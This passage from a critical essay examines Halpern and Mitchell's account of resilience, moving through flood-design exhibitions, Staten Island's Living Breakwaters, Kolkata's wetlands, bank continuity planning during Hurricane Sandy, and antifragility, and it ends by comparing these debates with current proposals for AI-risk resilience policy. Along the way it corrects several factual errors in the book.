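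Halpern draws an analogy between Songdo and finance. An engineer who has moved on to the next city is like a lender who has sold the loan, since neither has to wait for the result. But a credit default swap has a named party on each side and, unlike a prototype city, an end date. If the borrower defaults before then, one party owes the other a definite sum. Derivatives therefore have the kind of final settlement that, according to Halpern, demo logic avoids. The analogy helps show who leaves before the results are known, but it is not evidence that finance taught engineers to work this way.

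### Rising Currents and its flood designs

In 2010 the Museum of Modern Art in New York held *Rising Currents*, an exhibition of designs for a city with higher seas. The curator, Barry Bergdoll, thought architects were paying too little attention to climate change. The museum also pointed out that the recession had left many talented architects free to work on new ideas. Halpern calls this a "stunning statement" because it presents both unemployment and a coming disaster as opportunities.

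Two designs concern Halpern most. *Oyster-tecture*, by Kate Orff and her landscape architecture firm SCAPE, proposed growing oyster reefs as a barrier. Its pictures showed windsurfers in a lagoon and New Yorkers eating oysters at waterfront shacks. *New Aqueous City*, by the firm nARCHITECTS, included floating buildings and a video of a storm surge. The video ends with people waiting calmly on the roof of what looks like an expensive apartment building while a helicopter arrives in gentle light. Halpern compares this with the helicopter rescues in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina and asks who would be left behind.

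The question about the video is fair, but Halpern offers no evidence of how visitors reacted. They may have come away more worried about flooding, as Bergdoll hoped. By 2022 Halpern had softened her judgment of the designs themselves. She and Mitchell write that both projects "have great merit" and that their objection is to the politics the images might encourage, since the images leave out the city's inequality and degraded wetlands.

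Making the images less attractive might not satisfy such critics. *Reimagining the Built Environment and Community amid Climate Urgency* (2025), a review of that year's Venice Architecture Biennale, applies Halpern's idea to an exhibition with a dark, humid room warmed by waste heat from the air conditioning. Its pools represented the sea level rise expected in Venice by 2100. The reviewer objects that such well-managed discomfort can give visitors a misleading sense of control. If beautiful and unpleasant exhibits both have this effect, the problem is less beauty than expecting an exhibition to replace political decisions.

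Halpern also gets some of the history wrong. She writes that *Rising Currents* took place "moments before" Hurricane Sandy, but Sandy struck in October 2012, two years after the exhibition closed. Her essay correctly places *Oyster-tecture* at Brooklyn's Gowanus Canal, but the book places it on Staten Island. She and Mitchell both say that the design went on to receive $60 million, but the money went to a later SCAPE design, *Living Breakwaters*, for the Tottenville shore of Staten Island. Billion Oyster Project's *The Living Breakwaters* traces that later design to Rebuild by Design, a competition the federal housing department held after Sandy. Rebuild by Design's *Living Breakwaters* puts the award at $60 million and the full cost at $111 million.

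The designers had practical reasons for the project. Sandy's waves had knocked houses off their foundations in Tottenville and killed a 13-year-old girl and her father, according to ABC News' *These artificial reefs off a New York City beach help sea creatures*. Parts of the shore also lose more than three feet a year to erosion, WABC reports in *Living Breakwaters, Bluebelt program aim to prevent flooding in Staten Island* (2025). In *Living Breakwaters enters construction* (2021), SCAPE said the structures would break waves, slow and eventually reverse beach loss, and provide habitat for oysters and fish. The eight partly submerged structures were finished in 2024 and have a total length of 2,400 feet, according to 6sqft's *Project to protect Staten Island shores and restore marine life is complete* (2024).

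The finished project weakens one of Halpern's objections. She wrote that *Oyster-tecture* used up living creatures, since its oysters would slowly die in dirty, warming and increasingly acidic water. In Tottenville, stone and concrete stop the waves, so the breakwaters would still work if every oyster died. The Billion Oyster Project is adding live oysters to improve the habitat. Even a natural reef can grow as its oysters die, as long as enough young ones settle on the dead shells to replace them.

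The change from *Oyster-tecture* to *Living Breakwaters* resembles demo logic, since SCAPE took an idea from an exhibition and made a new version of it on a different shore. However, people can judge the result this time, because surveyors can measure whether the beach keeps shrinking and residents can see how the next storm affects their homes. The breakwaters also prevent some damage, although they cannot keep out a rising sea or address its causes.

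### The East Kolkata Wetlands

Halpern and Mitchell return to Kolkata in the book to describe a system that already protects the city. They write that Kolkata may be the only city of its size without sewage treatment plants. This is slightly overstated, since plants serve some outer districts, but much of the city's sewage goes to fish ponds on its eastern edge. In the 1980s a finance minister asked the sanitation engineer Dhrubajyoti Ghosh to find out how the city treated its waste. Ghosh learned, as local fishermen had long known, that algae grow in the shallow, sunlit ponds and release oxygen, which bacteria use to break down the sewage. Fish eat the algae and other plankton, and the fishermen sell the fish in the city.

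The wetlands also absorb floodwater and help refill the region's groundwater. In 2002 they joined the Ramsar list of internationally important wetlands, which in theory protects them. Halpern and Mitchell say developers have nevertheless taken over parts of the area, mostly by fraud, as they buy out poor fishing families. Ghosh called planning that leaves out the poor "cognitive apartheid". Richer cities are meanwhile trying to build their own wetlands. Northeastern University has installed experimental floating wetlands on the Charles River in Boston, designed to suppress algae growth.

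In Kolkata, environmentalists and some planners use resilience as an argument against development, saying that a city so exposed to rising seas may not survive without its wetlands. Halpern and Mitchell write that the Indian government also speaks of resilience, but mainly in the sense of cities as "engines of growth". Appealing to resilience therefore cannot settle the dispute until people say what they want to preserve. Based on Holling's definition, it would be more useful to ask how many ponds the city could lose before the rest could no longer treat its sewage. Halpern and Mitchell give no estimate.

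The case also complicates Halpern's claim that resilience displaces prevention. Keeping the ponds would make Kolkata more resilient and also prevent floods and disease. Here the two goals require the same decision, and the obstacle is the price of land.

Kar and Gebhardt reported in May 2026 that New Town's growth was still encroaching on the wetlands. Two months later, *Why are the East Kolkata Wetlands under threat?* (Maity, 2026) described a growing recognition in India and elsewhere that wetlands are vital natural infrastructure.

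## Business continuity after Hurricane Sandy and the question of whose resilience

Both the defenders of Kolkata's wetlands and the developers who build on them can appeal to resilience, because neither side has to say what should survive. Business continuity managers, however, have to list the services their company cannot do without. They then find out what each service depends on and arrange substitutes to keep it running whatever goes wrong.

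Halpern and Mitchell take their account of business continuity planning from the sociologist Andreas Folkers, whose *Das Sicherheitsdispositiv der Resilienz* (2018) traces the practice to the Cold War, when officials planned how government would keep working after a nuclear attack. Companies later used similar plans for computer failures, and banks took them more seriously after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

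Folkers interviewed continuity managers at an international German bank. One in New York told him that if a bomb went off while the payments team was at lunch, the team's work would move to Frankfurt or London. Each office therefore backs up the others. Banks also keep spare data centers and identify "critical staff", such as the operators without whom the computers are useless.

Banks use a separate method, operational risk management, to estimate what an interruption might cost and set aside capital to cover it. Continuity managers focus less on the size of the loss than on which processes cannot wait and how a delay at one bank would spread to others. Their approach suits dangers that Knight would have called uncertain, because they can work out what a bomb would disrupt without knowing how likely a bombing is.

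Halpern and Mitchell write that continuity planning at Goldman Sachs and other companies is marked by "the absence of the state". Folkers found much more government involvement. Regulators push banks to plan because a bank would otherwise consider only its own costs. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance each year of an outage that would cost it $100 million, and a backup data center that would prevent the outage costs $5 million a year. The bank's expected loss is $2 million a year, so it has no financial reason to build the center. If the outage would also cost other banks $300 million, the expected loss for all the banks is $8 million a year, and a regulator has good reason to require the center. Public bodies also plan for their own continuity. Willse and Kholdina (2015) described the continuity program of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, with Sandy as a case study.

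### Goldman Sachs during the storm

Hurricane Sandy reached New York on 29 October 2012. Halpern and Mitchell write that it left almost 10 million people without power, and that the damage was worst in minority and Black neighborhoods and in public housing in places such as Red Hook, Brooklyn. They contrast this with "a single gleaming building in Manhattan" that did have power, the headquarters of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The bank's continuity statement listed emergency electrical systems, spare servers, dispersed sites and what Halpern and Mitchell call the "triage of personnel". They infer that certain planners and engineers saw finance as the city's key service and believed much of the rest could "essentially be sacrificed" to keep it going. By that standard, New York was resilient once its banks were working, even if its public housing had no light or heat.

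Several details of this account are wrong. Halpern and Mitchell say that Sandy hit the New York area as a Category 3 hurricane, but according to *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Sandy* (Blake, Kimberlain and colleagues, 2013), it was a Category 3 only in eastern Cuba. It came ashore in New Jersey as a post-tropical cyclone with winds of 70 knots, about 80 miles an hour. It was so destructive because its enormous size drove a catastrophic storm surge onto the coast. The storm directly killed 72 people in the mid-Atlantic and northeastern states, and NOAA's *Hurricane/post-tropical cyclone Sandy, October 22-29, 2012* reports that at least 650,000 houses were damaged or destroyed.

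Goldman's tower was one of many buildings in Manhattan that had power during the blackout, which covered roughly the part of the island south of 39th Street. Much of Battery Park City, the riverside district where the tower stands, reportedly kept its electricity, so the tower's location may partly explain why it stayed lit. Flanagan (2012), in *Sandy Provides Lessons on Business Continuity Planning*, reported that rehearsed disaster plans had helped other companies too. In the Bronx, the housing cooperative Co-op City used its own power plant to keep the lights on for more than 40,000 people of mostly modest incomes. At NYU Langone Medical Center, however, the backup power failed and staff had to evacuate about 300 patients during the storm.

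The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also suspended trading until 31 October, Meek notes in *Business continuity after Hurricane Sandy*. The New York exchange had a plan to trade electronically without its floor, but dropped it the night before the storm, partly because firms were worried about their staff. So here the people in charge of a key financial service chose to interrupt it.

Halpern and Mitchell add that Goldman's managers care more about continuing services than about anticipating a particular disaster. But Sandy was well forecast, and according to the Futures Industry Association's *Industry Impact and Lessons Learned From Hurricane Sandy* (2019), the Northeast had time to prepare because government agencies were tracking the storm. Goldman's staff stacked sandbags around the tower, a precaution specific to flooding, so the firm relied on the forecast as well as its general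 plan.

### Unequal protection and sacrifice

Still, the contrast with Red Hook was real. Residents of its public housing went well over a week without power, and across the city the storm affected public housing buildings that were home to some 80,000 people. But Halpern and Mitchell's word "sacrificed" implies that one group lost something so that another could be safe, which is a stronger claim than that protection was unequal.

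Even if Goldman had owned no generators, Red Hook would still have been without power, because a generator burning stored fuel takes no electricity from anyone else. The bank could have deprived others less directly, for instance by buying fuel when it was scarce, but Halpern and Mitchell offer no evidence that it did.

After 2001, public authorities let Goldman Sachs finance its tower with about $1.65 billion of tax-exempt bonds from a program for rebuilding New York. Congress had capped the program at $8 billion, so the bank's share was not available to other builders, and the public gave up tax revenue on the interest. The bonds were not meant for repairing public housing, so this does not prove that Goldman's financing deprived Red Hook tenants of a generator. But public decisions helped make the tower possible, and people can fairly ask why those decisions favored a bank.

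It is also more accurate to accuse those responsible for public housing of neglecting tenants than of sacrificing them. Goldman did not owe the tenants of Red Hook backup power, but their landlord was a public authority with a duty to them, and it had left boilers and electrical equipment in basements that could flood. In 2015 the federal government agreed to provide about $3 billion for repairs and flood protection in the city's public housing, including backup generators. The money came three years late, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that planners had simply abandoned these tenants.

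The word "triage" can mislead in a similar way. In a bank's continuity plan, it means deciding which employees must keep working and from where. An employee told to stay home during a hurricane has not been abandoned, whereas triage in a hospital emergency can mean deciding who will go untreated.

Folkers makes a more limited claim that fits the evidence better. He warns that resilience may make it easier to refuse protection to the most vulnerable, because officials who admit that perfect security is impossible can then tell people to cope by themselves. But he still considers security a valid goal, since vulnerable people have a basic claim to it.

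### Antifragility and Black liberation

Halpern and Mitchell want to keep the idea of resilience, but they look for versions of it that could serve other people. One candidate comes from Nassim Taleb, a writer and former options trader. He calls something "antifragile" if it gains from shocks, and his test is whether random events bring it more upside than downside. A manager can apply this test without predicting specific events.

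For example, a trader pays $2 for an option, the right to buy a share later at today's price. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by $5, the option will be worth $5 or nothing, an average of $2.50, so the trader gains 50 cents on average. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by $10, the average gain is $3. Bigger swings benefit the trader, but the seller loses what the trader gains. Taleb himself objects to bankers who profit from volatility and leave the losses to taxpayers.

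Halpern and Mitchell call antifragility "remarkably similar" to Holling's resilience. The similarity is limited, because Holling's forest only has to persist through an outbreak, whereas something antifragile has to benefit from shocks. Taleb's example from evolution also raises the problem of acceptable loss again, since the gene pool gains from shocks that kill individual organisms.

The critical theorist Kara Keeling borrows the idea of antifragility for a very different purpose in *Queer Times, Black Futures*. She describes Taleb's book as neoliberal and concerned only with commerce, but she values its criticism of economists who claim to calculate the future. She argues that Black cultures are antifragile because they "build accidents and surprises into the modulations that enable them to endure". Halpern and Mitchell read this as recognizing that trauma has been continuous for Black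 people and that they have made it a source of creativity and of plans for freedom, not as justifying anyone's suffering.

Keeling uses "antifragile" more loosely than Taleb does. By Taleb's definition, Black people as a group would be antifragile only if slavery and segregation had done them more good than harm, which is absurd. Her claim makes sense for cultures, since a musical tradition can grow richer under conditions that ruin musicians' lives. The tradition deserves admiration for this, but its growth does not justify planners in tolerating those conditions.

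### Choosing what must continue

For Halpern and Mitchell, versions of resilience differ most clearly in what they keep continuous. Business continuity management, they write, protects the core business of one company, and ultimately whatever affects its profits or share price. Keeling makes the political objection using the example of Royal Dutch Shell. She argues that Shell depends on exploiting Black and Indigenous people, so planning for its survival rules out a future in which those people can thrive.

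Halpern and Mitchell conclude that continuity management requires the whole legal, political and social status quo to persist. This goes too far, because a bank's generator would work just as well after a tax increase or a change in housing policy. Their objection is stronger against a company that treats such reforms as disruptions and plans to resist them.

They propose that people first decide which services should never stop, such as fair access to health care, or food and emotional support for everyone during a pandemic, and then work out how sensors, data and algorithms could help. Continuity managers already work in much the same way, but under this proposal the public would choose the services. Co-op City's power plant shows that the same technology can protect ordinary households.

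Halpern and Mitchell reject the view, which they take from the theorist Fred Moten, that people can only tear down the present system and build something new. They argue that smartness is a patchwork of technologies and ideas that came together largely by accident, so people can take it apart and use the pieces differently. For example, health officials in the COVID-19 pandemic could use infection data to find the communities suffering most and direct care to them. Halpern and Mitchell say that the political right preferred to dismantle the systems for tracking and care, which left poor people to hope for the best. A reviewer of their work in the journal Leonardo agrees that total dismantling would be neither realistic nor desirable.

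This defense of tracking is in tension with the chapter's opening, where they list digital surveillance among the things societies accepted instead of preventing pandemics. The two passages are compatible if what matters is who uses the data and for what. But data can also be reused for harmful purposes. Singapore's government first said that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only for tracing contacts, then acknowledged in January 2021 that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Tools that officials can repurpose therefore need legal limits on how they are used.

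### The biopolitical learning consensus

The book's coda calls this alternative the "biopolitical learning consensus". Biopolitics is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for government that manages the life and health of populations. Halpern and Mitchell want people to keep using computers to learn about shared problems, but they want many different groups to have a say in what the computers measure and what counts as learning.

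They agree with the advocates of smartness that people cannot deal with modern problems by unaided reasoning. They think this is because no single group can define what is rational for everyone. They also prefer thinking about populations to thinking about markets, because a market reflects a difference between people only when it affects a price. They see a resemblance between smart systems and democracy, in which the losing side can reopen a question after a vote, because both make decisions without treating any of them as final.

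One of their examples shows how much this leaves out. They write that big data and algorithms enabled critics to prove to the US Supreme Court that North Carolina's electoral districts had been gerrymandered, or drawn to favor one side. In that case, *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), an expert used a computer to generate more than 24,000 alternative maps, and over 99% of them would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real one. A panel of three federal judges in North Carolina struck down the real map in 2018. The Supreme Court's majority accepted that the map was highly partisan, but overturned the panel's decision and ruled that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering.

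In *It's Not What You Think*, the philosopher Evan Selinger (2023) finds both the book's examples and its remedy unclear. He writes that the book concentrates on ideas and gives too few adequate illustrations. He makes an exception for Hudson Yards, a luxury development in Manhattan whose designers promised protection from floods and terrorist attacks, and accepts the book's criticism that only people who can afford to live there will benefit. Hudson Yards is a clearer example than Goldman Sachs because its developers sell the protection together with the apartments, though it too shows unequal protection and not sacrifice.

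After three readings, Selinger still wished he knew how Halpern and Mitchell want people to embrace "learning processes that take place largely within computer systems". But that phrase describes the smartness mandate, which they oppose. For their own alternative, they write "at least partly" instead of "largely". The book also has some concrete answers to his question, including the pandemic tracking, the list of services and Simard's use of forest data. His complaint about the remedy still largely stands, because they don't explain who would draw up the list or what would happen when groups disagreed about it.

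Another reviewer, Heckman (2023), doubts that measures other than price would help. In *Orit Halpern and Robert Mitchell, The Smartness Mandate*, he points to social credit scores, which reward obedience without prices, and finds it hard to believe that esoteric algorithms "would make power more transparent or accessible". He also worries that institutions escape responsibility when they present every failure as material for the next version.

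Halpern and Mitchell are less optimistic than this suggests. They call smartness "fundamentally ambivalent" toward democracy and claim only that it fits democracy better than neoliberalism does. They give two examples of measures other than price, Wikipedia and the ranking of web pages. Anyone can read the history of a Wikipedia article and argue with its editors, but search companies keep the details of their rankings secret. Replacing price therefore doesn't make power open unless people can also inspect and challenge the new measure, and Halpern and Mitchell do not explain how they would guarantee this.

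### Resilience as a policy for AI risk

The question of whose resilience also applies to a current debate about artificial intelligence. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) calls for resilience at the core of national AI strategy. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is entering critical American infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

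Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society at a pace that depends more on people and organizations than on the technology. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defense in addition to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

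Kapoor and Narayanan give a fuller argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They define resilience as a system's capacity to "withstand and adapt to harm", and compare it with nonproliferation, which means preventing most people from getting dangerous capabilities. Governments could partly control nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions might therefore delay access by a few months, and stricter ones would require governments to control which models and research people may publish.

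Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread through the internet, governments did not ban computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their software and repaired it faster. Defenders also benefited from freely available programs that find flaws automatically, partly because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic biological material and tracking access to dangerous substances. They think governments neglect such measures because many agencies would have to cooperate, whereas an executive acting alone can restrict a few companies.

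Halpern and Mitchell's book appeared before these proposals, so they did not make this comparison themselves. Their complaint that resilience replaces prevention does not fit the proposals well, because a supplier that refuses a dangerous order prevents an attack, even if Kapoor and Narayanan call the policy resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan also say whom they want to protect, naming schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and small government agencies as places that lack defenses.

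The harder question is who will pay. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies", but the costs then fall on taxpayers, or on the schools and hospitals themselves. A large bank can employ people to repair its software within days of learning about a flaw, while a small hospital may have nobody to do it. Without public money, the pattern of 2012 will probably repeat, with well-protected firms a few miles from exposed public institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan call for public investment but admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work.

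Resilience also does little against a harm that leaves nothing to recover, which is a strong reason to keep alignment and other preventive measures among the defenses, as Kapoor and colleagues do. A levy on AI companies could meet the objection about cost, though so far some of the money is coming voluntarily. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. These grants may do a great deal of good, but they let an organization tied to a leading AI developer choose what to protect.
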